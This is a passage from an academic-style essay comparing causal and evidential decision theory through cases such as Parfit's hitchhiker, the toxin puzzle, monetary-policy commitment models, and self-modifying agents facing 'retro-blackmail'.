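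The defence is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, because the buyer could have kept his dollar. Gallow concedes that the agent who pays $60 to exchange cannot blame its losses on its opportunities, because an agent that never paid to switch would make more money from the same boxes. The buyer also knew that the box he chose would probably be the empty one, which weakens the reply still open to a defender of CDT, that there was a full box and he just did not know which one it was.

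Gallow's defence is that we should not judge an agent's rationality by the outcome of a sequence of choices if the agent cannot bind its later selves. He regards its losses as the tragedy of the commons mentioned earlier, in which each self chooses reasonably but together they do badly. This might excuse the buyer's payment on Monday, but Tuesday's offer involves only one choice and loses him money on its own. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that Dutch books supply some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility, so it would be odd to reject them here. Someone who accepts expected utility for other reasons can resist this point.

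One could instead modify CDT so that the buyer considers several sets of credences, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is probably empty, and judges each act by the credences that are worst for it. He would then refuse both boxes. In Newcomb's problem he would still take both boxes, since that yields $1,000 more on any credences. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention this as one way to avoid exploitation, though it gives up the formulas for CDT that use a single credence in each state.

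Even if the seller's offer refutes CDT, it does not follow that the agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem, because one can defend taking both without accepting CDT. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the dominance principle behind the usual argument for two-boxing. They defend two-boxing with a different principle, which connects rational choice with guidance and with getting the most actual value.

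### Wells's case against EDT

EDT agents refuse the seller's boxes, so they have no reason to pay on Monday. But Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), argues that they lose money in another sequence. He accepts that one-boxers are richer than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, but compares the one-boxers to people who receive $1,000,000 for having blue eyes. He argues that a fair comparison must give the followers of both theories the same opportunities.

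In his example, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, although paying brings no benefit. After someone has filled the box, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay and sets a light accordingly:

| | Predicted to take it for free | Predicted to pay $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The box contains the cheque | Light on | A coin decides |
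| The box contains the invoice | A coin decides | Light off |

The agent will see the light before it chooses, unless it pays a fee of $2,000 not to look. Suppose that the predictor is always right. If an EDT agent sees that the light is on, paying $3,000 is evidence that the predictor expected this, which would mean that the box contains the cheque. Taking the box for free leaves a one-third chance of the invoice. If the light is off, taking the box for free is evidence that it contains the invoice, while paying leaves a one-third chance of the cheque. The expected returns under EDT are

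| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take the box for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

So the EDT agent will pay $3,000 for the box whatever it sees. Before looking, it considers both acts equally likely to get it the cheque, so taking the box for free is worth $1,000 on average and paying for it is worth −$2,000. It therefore pays the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. Since the box's contents depend only on the coin, Wells concludes that the EDT agent is poorer because it chooses badly.

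The fee resembles the buyer's 20 cents, since each agent pays to prevent a later choice that it could make differently. The EDT agent would not need to pay if it could bind itself to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that the CDT agent cannot bind itself either but does better. An EDT defender can make the same reply to Gallow in the case of Tuesday's boxes, where the EDT agent cannot bind itself and loses nothing. The two cases still differ, because the EDT agent's ranking changes when it sees the light, while the buyer's changes without new information.

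Ahmed replies to Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He denies that Wells has described a problem where EDT agents do worse than CDT agents given the same opportunities. He distinguishes four problems that Wells's example could represent, and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. He also offers a case where CDT agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents but end up poorer.

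*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) explains the objection that the two agents are in different positions at the first stage because they know different things about what they will do later. Weatherson doubts that this helps EDT. One-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs about what they will do, and hence about what is in the opaque box, so the same objection would rule out using their wealth as an argument for one-boxing.

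Weatherson gives a case that avoids the objection. A player sees whether a coin has landed heads or tails and announces "up" or "down". A predictor has already forecast the player's strategy and, after hearing the announcement, guesses how the coin landed. If the announcement is uninformative or unexpected, the predictor guesses at random. The player's payoffs are

| | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
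|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "up" after heads. After tails, an EDT agent says "down", because a predictor who foresaw this will guess correctly and the agent will get 44. Saying "up" would be evidence that the predictor expected "up" both times and has to guess at random, which would give the agent an average of 34. The EDT agent therefore averages 42 over the whole game. An agent following Gallow's version of CDT also says "up" after tails. The predictor learns nothing from this and guesses at random, so the agent averages 127, mostly because it sometimes gets the 400.

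If the 400 were any positive number below 60, the EDT agent would be richer on average, even though the advice of both theories would stay the same. That payoff is available only after heads, when the theories agree, so it doesn't affect the choice on which they differ. Weatherson concludes that supporters of EDT cannot use average wealth to argue for their theory. He does not claim to have refuted EDT, and Rothfus's general result is a further reason not to think that only one of the theories has trouble with sequences of choices. In the case of the seller's offer, however, the buyer ends up with less money than if he had refused, so that case does not depend on comparing the followers of two theories.

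## When other people respond to the agent's plan

The seller of the two boxes profited because she acted first, on a forecast of what the buyer would do. People who mean each other no harm often act in the same order. A bank lends money because it expects the borrower to repay, and a farmer helps with a neighbour's harvest because he expects help with his own. When the borrower or the neighbour has to act, they have already received the loan or the help. Under CDT, that gives them no reason to reciprocate, because nothing they do now can change it.

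### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a motorist whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other person on the road is a stranger. The motorist has no money with him, but promises the stranger a large reward if she drives him home. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise. The stranger can tell, so she leaves him in the desert all night.

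The motorist would get home if he decided to keep his promise, but Parfit argues that nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. The motorist knows that he never acts against his own interests, so he cannot sincerely decide to pay.

The stakes are higher in later versions, such as the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, where the hitchhiker is dying of thirst and the driver is selfish and an expert at reading faces. Suppose her life is worth $1,000,000 to her and the payment is $1,000. The driver will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him there, and his prediction is correct with probability q, whichever policy she has.

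```
U(policy of paying)   = q × (1,000,000 − 1,000)
U(policy of refusing) = (1 − q) × 1,000,000
```

Paying is the better policy whenever q is above about 0.5003. If q is 0.9, the policy of paying is worth $899,100 and the policy of refusing is worth $100,000. But once the hitchhiker is in town, paying costs her $1,000 and cannot affect whether the driver rescued her. Under CDT she therefore refuses, and a driver who foresees this leaves her in the desert.

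EDT gives the same advice in town as in the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has already seen the million. The Alignment Forum entry notes that the two cases are similar.

The hitchhiker's preferences never change, and she learns nothing on the way that she had not allowed for. Her act still differs from her plan because her chance of reaching town depends on what she would do there. The value of her policy is the probability that she reaches town multiplied by what she has once she is there. While she is in the desert, a change in what she would do in town alters both factors, but once she arrives only the second can still vary, and she increases it by keeping her money.

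Parfit does not think his case refutes the theory that each of us should do what is best for ourselves. The motorist suffers because of his disposition, and on that theory he should become trustworthy if he can. A causal decision theorist can say the same about the hitchhiker and still hold that paying in town would be a mistake.

### Threats

A threat can also depend on someone expecting the agent to do something later that makes it worse off. Suppose that a defender would lose 100 if attacked, and would lose another 50 and gain nothing by retaliating. A potential attacker forecasts with accuracy q whether the defender would retaliate, and attacks only if he expects no retaliation.

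```
U(policy of retaliating)     = (1 − q) × (−150)
U(policy of not retaliating) = q × (−100)
```

Retaliating is the better policy if q is above 0.6. When q is 0.9, the defender loses 15 on average with a policy of retaliating and 90 with a policy of not retaliating. Once an attack has happened, however, the defender loses 150 if it retaliates and 100 if it doesn't. A defender that follows CDT therefore doesn't retaliate, and an attacker who understands this won't expect it to.

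Philosophers first discussed the problem mainly as a moral one, with nuclear weapons in mind. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 2021, first published in 1978) considers a defender who threatens retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out, perhaps because it would harm bystanders. The intention seems evil, yet it may prevent the offence. *Devil's Bargains* (Lewis 1984) describes the paradox that it may be right to form the intention and wrong to fulfil it. Anthony Kenny avoided the paradox by holding that forming the intention is wrong, and David Gauthier by holding that fulfilling it is right.

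Parfit gives a reason to think that both halves can be true, at least where self-interest is concerned. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that being "inalienably and manifestly rational" is not always an advantage in a conflict (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In Parfit's story, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all even if he obeys, so he takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short time and begs the robber to go ahead. Since threats can no longer influence the man, the robber's best course is to flee. It was rational for the man to take the drug and to stay under its influence while the robber was in the house, but what he did in that state was still irrational. By the same reasoning, a defender may have good reason to become someone who retaliates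 but no good reason to actually retaliate.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) rejects this separation. His main example is a farmer whose crops ripen a week before his neighbour's. Both would do better by harvesting together, but the neighbour will help first only if he expects help in return. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he is a poor liar. If he considers only the consequences of each act, he will not return the help, the neighbour will know this, and both will harvest alone.

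Gauthier argues that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. The farmer wants to give a sincere assurance, and he can do so only if he believes that he will have sufficient reason to keep it. He can't get around this by planning to treat that reason as outweighed next week, because he would know about the plan when he gave the assurance. Gauthier therefore proposes that an agent should keep a commitment if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made one. By this test, the farmer should return the help and the hitchhiker should pay, since she ends up with $999,000 instead of dying in the desert.

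The defender fails this test because retaliating leaves it at −150, whereas without the threat it would have suffered only the attack, at −100. Gauthier had earlier argued that an agent should carry out a failed threat if issuing the threat had been its best bet. He withdrew this because the agent learns from the failure that its course of action did not work. The farmer, by contrast, has to return the help only because his assurance worked.

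Gauthier allows some threats as part of a wider policy. A firm that always retaliates against price cuts may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. He excludes "apocalyptic" threats, however small the chance of having to carry one out, because doing so would harm the agent more than the whole policy could benefit it.

The test also prevents an agent from making some profitable assurances. In another of Gauthier's examples, mutual help is worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, while harvesting alone is worth 5. An unconditional assurance would have an expected value of 6.4 for him. But if he is unlucky, keeping it would leave him worse off than if he had never given it, so the test allows him to promise help only on the condition that he is lucky. The neighbour gets 10 from mutual help, 0 if he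 helps for nothing and 9 from working alone. He turns down the conditional promise because its expected value for him is only 8. An agent that judged its policies ex ante, as in updateless choice, would give the unconditional assurance and keep it.

Gauthier and Parfit agree that being trustworthy benefits the agent, but they disagree about whether this makes the trustworthy act rational when the time comes to perform it. Gauthier judges the rationality of ways of deliberating, by asking which one best serves the agent's aim. Parfit judges the act itself, as CDT does, and the benefits of having been trusted are not consequences of that act.

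### Governments and inflation

Economists found the same conflict in public policy, where people can foresee the government's response without reading anyone's face. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. But if people did build there, the government's best response would be to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this and build, and the government then pays for the dams. Patents raise a similar difficulty. Once an invention exists, it is most efficient to let everyone use it freely, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

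Kydland and Prescott express the problem in a model with two periods. The government makes decisions g₁ and g₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does overall. People look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on what they expect g₂ to be. If they forecast it correctly, the best plan satisfies

```
[∂S/∂g₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂g₂]
  + ∂x₁/∂g₂ × [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁] = 0
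```

The first line gives the effects of g₂ in the second period. The second line gives its effects through x₁, which people chose earlier based on the policy they expected. When the second period arrives, x₁ is fixed, so a government that chooses the best act for its current situation ignores the second line. It follows the best plan only if the second line is zero, which requires either that people did not respond to the expected policy or that their response made no difference to society.

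Kydland and Prescott emphasise that the government's loss is "not due to myopia", because each decision takes its effects on the whole future into account. The government is optimising timestep by timestep in the look-ahead sense, and it still does worse than it could. The problem can also arise without a conflict of interests. The model assumes an agreed social objective, and Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households.

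Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, apply the idea to inflation. Inflation is costly, but inflation that people did not expect can bring some benefits. It can raise employment, and it reduces the real value of the government's debt. Barro and Gordon estimated that a surprise of one percentage point would have taken about $10 billion off the value of the US public debt in 1981. Their policymaker wants to minimise

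```
loss = (a/2) × inflation² − b × (inflation − expected inflation)
```

Here a measures how harmful inflation is, and b measures the benefit of surprising people. Let a be 1 and b be 4, with inflation in per cent. People form their expectations before the policymaker chooses. Raising inflation slightly adds harm at a rate of a × inflation and benefit at a rate of b, so the policymaker raises it until the two rates are equal, at b/a, or 4%. People who understand these incentives expect 4%, so the inflation does harm without surprising anyone or bringing any benefit.

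| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose afresh each period | 4% | 4% | 8 |
| Follow a rule that people believe | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Break the rule after people have believed it | 0% | 4% | −8 |

Whatever people expect, 4% inflation gives a loss 8 lower than zero inflation does. This is a dominance argument for 4%, like the argument for taking both of Newcomb's boxes. But if people expect the policymaker to follow it, the loss at either rate is 16 higher than if they expect zero inflation, just as someone likely to take both boxes usually finds the opaque box empty.

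Choosing act by act can lead to worse results than the best policy even when the public forecasts policy imperfectly. If expected inflation rose by only half a point for every point the policymaker planned, the best policy would be 2% inflation, but choosing afresh each period would still lead to 4%. Kydland and Prescott likewise argue that partial predictability is enough to make the best act each period a poor guide to the best policy.

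A good rule can prescribe different inflation in different periods. Barro and Gordon also let b vary, with the policymaker learning its value after people have formed their expectations. Suppose b is equally likely to be 2 or 6. The best rule, if people believe it, prescribes 2% deflation when b is 2 and 2% inflation when b is 6. The loss is then 6 in the first case and −10 in the second, or −2 on average.

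The deflation looks pointless when the time comes, because holding prices steady would reduce the loss from 6 to zero. But if the policymaker were going to do that, people would expect 1% inflation on average instead of none. Surprising them when b is 6 would then bring less benefit, and the average loss would be −1. The outcome after one observation therefore depends on what the policymaker would do after the other.

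### How other people learn of a plan

People can respond to a plan because they observe the agent forming it, infer it from past conduct, or predict it from traits the agent already has. CDT treats these cases differently because it counts only what a present act can still influence.

In Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), only forming the plan matters. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will have the money hours before it is time to drink, and you need not drink to keep it. If you can choose to form the intention, CDT counts the payment as an effect of that choice and recommends forming it. When the time comes to drink, CDT recommends not drinking. But you cannot intend to drink if you are sure that you will not, so you are in the same position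 as Parfit's motorist.

An agent that can influence how others see its plan has reason to do so, even if the influence is slight. For the hitchhiker, each percentage point added to her chance of rescue is worth about $10,000, while the payment costs her at most $1,000. If resolving to pay would make her face more convincing and also lead her to pay, CDT favours the resolution. But if she expects to abandon the resolution in town, it will not help her with a driver who can read her face.

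When people rely on past conduct, CDT counts each act's effects on those who learn of it later. A borrower has an ordinary causal reason to repay a loan, because repaying makes future lenders more willing to trust him. But this reason depends on the loans still to come. Repaying can't affect the current lender's decision, which was based on the borrower's earlier record.

An agent has the least influence over other people's responses when they respond to traits it already has. A lender may judge borrowers by their temperament, or the public may judge a central banker by her known opinions. Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration affects expectations immediately, so people can respond to the new government before it has done anything. The agent's present act cannot affect such a forecast, just as it cannot affect the prediction in Newcomb's problem. If the agent could change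 the trait before anyone made the forecast, it would count that change as an act with effects.

These ways of learning about a plan often occur together. The driver in the desert may be seeing a decision the hitchhiker has just made, a temperament she has had since childhood, or both. If the hitchhiker follows CDT, she should count only what her present thinking can change. Once she is in town, she can no longer influence the driver's forecast.

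### Reputation

Repeated dealings give a causal agent a reason to act as the better policy requires, because what it does now affects what people will expect next time. If later drivers will hear whether the hitchhiker paid, and will refuse to help her if she did not, she should pay if her chance of needing another rescue is above about 0.1%. She would be paying to secure future help, so it makes no difference that her present rescue is in the past.

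Barro and Gordon calculate how far reputation can replace a binding rule. In their model, people trust the policymaker as long as inflation in the previous period was what they expected. If it was not, they expect 4% inflation for one period and then trust the policymaker again. The policymaker gives next period's losses a weight of δ relative to this period's, where δ is less than 1. Breaking a rule of zero inflation reduces the loss by 8 now and increases it by 8 next period, which counts as only 8δ, so the policymaker would break the rule. People can work this out, so they never believe the rule.

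They can believe a slightly looser one. If the rule allows inflation of r, then

```
gain from breaking the rule now = (a/2) × (b/a − r)²
cost next period                = δ × (a/2) × [(b/a)² − r²]
```

The lowest inflation that the policymaker would have no incentive to exceed is where the two are equal:

```
r = (b/a) × (1 − δ)/(1 + δ)
```

With δ at 0.9, this rate is about 0.2%, and the loss is only 0.02. With δ at 0.5, the rate is about 1.3%. If the policymaker does not care about the future, it is 4%, the same as when there is no reputation to lose. Barro and Gordon expect the weight on the future to fall during a war, which would raise inflation.

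These results depend on how long people stay distrustful. If they expected 4% inflation for two periods after a breach, the policymaker's loss from those periods would be 8 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 13.7, and the policymaker would keep inflation at zero. Barro and Gordon could not determine how long a punishment people would settle on. In their basic model, longer punishments are always at least as good, because nobody ever has to impose one. But if people sometimes mistook bad luck for a broken promise, they would punish policymakers who had kept to the rule, so a limited punishment would probably be better.

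Reputation fails in a last round that everyone can foresee. Gauthier's farmer is leaving for Florida, so he has no future harvest to lose by refusing to help. Earlier rounds may fail too. If people know that the policymaker will choose 4% in the final period whatever happens, keeping the rule in the period before brings no benefit, so they expect 4% in that period as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the present. An end that might come at any time weakens reputation less. A 10% chance each period that the dealings will stop reduces δ from 0.9 to 0.81, which raises the lowest inflation that reputation can support from about 0.2% to 0.4%.

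Even when people know which round is the last, some cooperation can survive if they are unsure about the policymaker's preferences. Barro and Gordon cite models by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in which people learn about someone's preferences from what they do. An opportunist may then gain by behaving for a while like someone who values keeping promises. This gives a causal agent reason to cooperate in early rounds, but not in the last.

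A breach that nobody notices does not damage the agent's reputation. If people noticed only half the breaches, the policymaker with δ at 0.9 would count only half of the later loss, and the lowest inflation it could sustain would rise to about 1.5%. If they noticed none, that rate would return to 4%. A hitchhiker who will never need another lift, or whose driver will tell nobody what she did, is in the same position. Under CDT she has no reason to pay once she reaches town, so a driver who understands her will take her there only if she can bind herself before they leave.

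## Committing in advance and rewriting one's own decision rule

A causal agent can evaluate binding itself in advance as it would any other act. Suppose it learns that it will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and that a predictor who is right 95% of the time will study it tonight. If it does nothing, it will take both boxes, so it expects $51,000. If this afternoon it installs a device that will stop it from touching the transparent box, it expects $950,000, because the predictor will be studying an agent that can only take one box. The device is therefore worth up to $899,000 to the agent this afternoon. Tomorrow morning, after the prediction has been made, installing it could only cost the agent the $1,000 in the transparent box.

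The hitchhiker likewise has a causal reason to bind herself before she leaves the desert, but it is harder to say what could bind her.

### Outside devices

An agent can remove a later option, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, or make it less attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests milder methods for a person who keeps spending her retirement savings. She could join a scheme that takes a share of her pay automatically, penalises withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. If she hates breaking promises, she could promise a concerned friend that she will save.

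In Newcomb's problem, the agent could leave $2,000 with a friend, who will keep it if the agent takes both boxes. Taking both would then earn the agent an extra $1,000 but forfeit the $2,000. CDT would therefore recommend taking one box when the time comes, so the agent could do so without breaking its own rule.

A commitment device meant to influence other people works only if they respond to it. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) represents a commitment as an intervention on a player's whole decision rule. In its example, the committing player gets a payoff of 3 if the other player can see the commitment. If the commitment is private, the other player plays as before and the committing player gets only 2. The visible commitment leaves neither player worse off than in the original equilibrium.

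Outside commitment devices can take a lot of time and money to arrange. Some philosophers have argued that a rational agent often does not need them, because a firm decision is enough.

### Whether resolve can bind

Kavka's toxin puzzle tests this idea. A billionaire offers you $1 million for intending to drink a toxin that would make you ill for a day. You may not use outside help, such as betting someone that you will drink it or hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention. Suppose that the day's illness is as bad for you as losing $10,000.

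| Course of action | Result |
|---|---|
| Intend to drink, then drink | $990,000 |
| Intend to drink, then leave the toxin | $1,000,000 |
| Do not intend to drink | $0 |

The middle course has the best outcome, but someone who follows CDT expects not to drink the toxin in the afternoon, so she cannot form the intention to drink it and gets nothing.

Gauthier's argument about assurances also applies here. You might sincerely intend to drink and later change your mind, but you cannot choose in advance to do both, because choosing to intend something involves expecting to do it. Of the courses you can choose, intending to drink and then drinking is the best. Gauthier takes this to be a reason for drinking as well as for forming the intention. The philosopher Edward McClennen reaches the same conclusion in his defence of resolute choice, and like Gauthier he assesses ways of deliberating instead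 of single acts. Both think that if you did well to adopt the plan of drinking the toxin, you are rationally required to drink it.

A defender of CDT could reply that a rational person cannot get any money from this billionaire, just as a poor liar cannot profit from lying. Gauthier rejects the comparison because a lack of talent limits what someone can do, whereas a rational person can do anything she would do if she had sufficient reason. But he grants that her beliefs about what is rational can limit what she can intend, so she cannot intend to drink if she thinks drinking would be irrational.

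So it matters whether she would have sufficient reason to drink in the afternoon. Many philosophers think she would not, because by then the money is either in her account or not, and drinking the toxin would only make her ill for a day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide agreement that the man with Quinn's electric device should at some point refuse to turn it up, but no such agreement that drinking the toxin is rational. Those who find drinking it absurd count this against Gauthier's and McClennen's theories. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) also criticises both of their answers, which depend on a connection between rationally forming an intention and rationally carrying it out.

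Resolve might instead work by changing what is at stake. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) considers treating a resolution as a promise to yourself, which would give you a new reason to drink, and compares this to Ainslie's "private side bets". CDT can take account of this reason if breaking the resolution would have bad effects. Suppose breaking it would make it harder to rely on your own resolutions afterwards, and being able to rely on them is worth more than $10,000 to you. Drinking is then the causally best act. But someone who will never need another resolution would not lose anything of this kind by breaking this one. Also, the person who receives a promise can usually release the one who made it, so you could easily release yourself.

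Other changes in your psychology could have the same effect. If you had a superstitious fear of taking the money without drinking, you would find it easy to intend to drink, though you could hardly adopt the fear on purpose. Nozick thought that acts could also have symbolic utility from what they stand for. If drinking stood for being someone who keeps their word, and you cared enough about that, CDT would recommend drinking. In each case you would still choose by consequences, but you would fear or value something new.

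In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (2009) argues that we settle on partial plans in advance, fill them in later, and use them to organise our own activities and coordinate with other people. We couldn't do this if we reopened every plan whenever our preferences shifted. But he does not think we should always carry out our plans. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, explains that Bratman finds resolute choice too restrictive, because it prevents people from responding to a new assessment of their options, and sophisticated choice too weak, because it cannot explain why someone should ever keep an intention they no longer prefer to carry out.

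Bratman instead proposes a general pressure to keep to a plan that has nothing wrong with it, and says you should also consider how you will see things once the plan is complete. The person saving for retirement can expect to regret giving in to one indulgence after another, so she should keep saving. This test doesn't support drinking the toxin, because by the evening someone who left it alone has a million dollars, good health and nothing to regret.

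Even resisting temptation may not require resolve. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman describe someone who is surfing the web when they should be writing a memo. One more second of surfing will never prevent this person from finishing the memo. They need to stop early enough to finish it, but they don't have to plan the moment in advance.

A resolution binds an agent that strictly follows CDT only if its effects last until the time to act. The resolution may change the agent's desires or put its self-trust at stake, and both count under CDT. Having once resolved to drink does not by itself give the agent a reason to drink, because the resolution is in the past.

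### Constrained maximisation

Gauthier designed his earlier theory, constrained maximisation, for people who make agreements and have to judge each other's characters, unlike the billionaire in the toxin puzzle, who somehow detects a single intention. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people it expects to keep theirs, and otherwise does what is best for itself. A straightforward maximiser breaks an agreement whenever it would gain by doing so. Gauthier argued that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often tell which kind they are, and that constrained maximisers do better because others will make agreements with them.

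How much better depends on who else is around. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability q, and otherwise both defect. The average payoffs are

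```
constrained     = 1 + r × p − (1 − r) × q
straightforward = 1 + 2 × r × q
```

Let p be 0.8 and q be 0.2. If half the population are constrained maximisers, a constrained maximiser averages 1.3 and a straightforward maximiser averages 1.2. If only a fifth are constrained maximisers, the averages are 1 and 1.08, so it is better to be a straightforward maximiser.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's model but contends that the argument applies only to a single person joining a population whose members follow fixed rules without choosing them. If everyone is choosing a disposition, nobody can take r, the proportion of constrained maximisers, as given. In the example, if few people were constrained maximisers, nobody would have a reason to become one.

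Where the argument works, a causal agent that knows how to acquire the disposition can accept the argument as a reason to do so. People can rarely change their characters at will, but a computer program might be able to.

### What a causal agent would install

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) considers a CDT agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure. Someone is about to copy the agent, which will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If the agent leaves its program alone, both will defect and get a payoff of 1 each. If it edits itself to cooperate before it is copied, the copy will inherit the edit, and both will cooperate and get 2 each. CDT recommends the edit because it causes the copy to cooperate.

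If the agent misses this chance and gets another one after the copying, CDT recommends leaving the program alone. Each copy now regards the other's choice as independent of its own, so it expects to lose 1 if it edits itself to cooperate. The agent's preferences haven't changed, but it can no longer influence both copies' choices. Soares and Fallenstein use "optimization target" to mean an agent's preferences together with how it evaluates possible acts. They describe CDT's target as drifting over time, which a CDT agent has reason to prevent.

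On one account, a CDT agent that can edit itself at time t will install a rule under which it always does what would have been best according to causal reasoning at t. Some writers call the result "Son of CDT". Suppose the agent edits itself at noon, and two predictors each set up Newcomb's boxes for it, one at 11 a.m. and the other at 1 p.m. The agent will choose from both pairs in the evening.

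At noon, the agent cannot affect the 11 a.m. prediction, so for that prediction it installs a rule of taking both boxes, which is worth $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. The 1 p.m. prediction depends on the program the agent is about to write, so there it installs a rule of taking only the opaque box, for the same reason that it would install a commitment device before a predictor studied it.

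| | Prediction at 11 a.m. | Prediction at 1 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| What the predictor examined | The original program | The edited program |
| Can the noon edit affect the prediction? | No | Yes |
| The successor's choice in the evening | Both boxes | One box |
| Payoff if the prediction is correct | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

By evening both predictions have been made, and the successor can affect neither. It treats them differently only because one was made before its predecessor wrote it and the other after.

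The source of the predictor's information matters more than when it makes the prediction. Arbital's *Son of CDT* considers a predictor that examines the original CDT agent and works out which successor that agent would write. The successor takes both boxes from that predictor, because the edit did not influence the predictor's information. So if the 1 p.m. predictor had used only a copy of the program saved at 11, the successor would take both of its boxes too. If the predictor used both the old copy and the new program, the agent would install one-boxing as long as the edit raised the probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. Any agents the successor creates will treat the moment of the original edit in the same way.

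People who have discussed this successor online disagree about how generally the description holds. A CDT agent installs whatever program it expects to have the best effects, which depends on the problems it expects to meet. If it expected someone to give large rewards to agents that choose alphabetically, it would install a program that chooses alphabetically. The description therefore assumes that other people care only about what the successor would choose, not how it chooses.

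Some also think that a CDT agent might install a successor that respects all predictions, including those made before the edit. The agent would have no causal reason to avoid this if it expected that no prediction based on its old program would matter again, perhaps because predictors would repeat their forecasts after any edit. This successor would then behave like one that respects only later predictions, and the agent might install whichever was easier to write. But if the agent expects to face an old forecast, then by its own reasoning, a successor that respects that forecast needlessly gives up money.

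### Retro-blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein argue that this gap in the successor's behaviour could be expensive. In their example, an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code has written a computer virus that would crash the market. If the virus activates, it will cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once the virus is released, the researcher can stop it only if the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher avoids risk, so will release the virus only if the agent is almost certain to pay.

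Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this and releases the virus. An agent would be safe if it had edited itself to refuse payment before the researcher obtained its code.

In the version called retro-blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code. The agent still has an opportunity to edit itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher has to use the old code to forecast whether the agent will take that opportunity. The agent's losses, in millions of dollars, are

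| | Researcher forecasts the edit | Researcher forecasts no edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edit itself to refuse | 0 | 150 |
| Leave its program alone | 0 | 100 |

The edit cannot affect the forecast, which depends on the old code. If the researcher forecasts the edit, the agent is safe whether or not it makes the edit. If not, the virus is coming, and the agent will do better if it can still pay. Leaving the program alone is never worse and may be better, so the agent does not edit itself. The researcher foresees this and collects $100 million. An agent whose original code led it to make the edit would have lost nothing.

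The table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with editing corresponding to taking one box. A CDT agent would pay to avoid the edit. If it is certain the researcher will forecast no edit, refusing to pay the blackmailer would cost it an extra $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that it might therefore pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the edit. If its credence in that forecast were one half, it would pay up to $25 million.

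Acting earlier does not help, because the researcher reasons from the program as it was first written, and no edit the agent makes once it is running can change that original. Every successor it would install also pays the blackmailer. Soares and Fallenstein use the case to answer people who expect an intelligent system to repair its own decision procedure. They argue that such a system will get better at achieving its current target but will not, by default, replace that target with a better one.

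A defender of CDT can treat this case the way they treat Newcomb's problem. On this view, the researcher was going to release the virus anyway, and the agent saved $50 million by keeping its ability to pay. Someone who already accepts two-boxing has no new reason to give it up. But they have to accept that a CDT agent with complete control over its own program will keep a weakness that its programmers would have wanted to remove.

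### Whether a theory can recommend its own replacement

CDT sometimes advises an agent to stop following CDT. Decision theorists call such a theory "unstable under reflection" or "not self-recommending", and Soares and Fallenstein attribute a similar instability to EDT. A theory is self-effacing if it advises people to believe some other theory. Such a theory can seem to fail by its own standards and therefore to be wrong.

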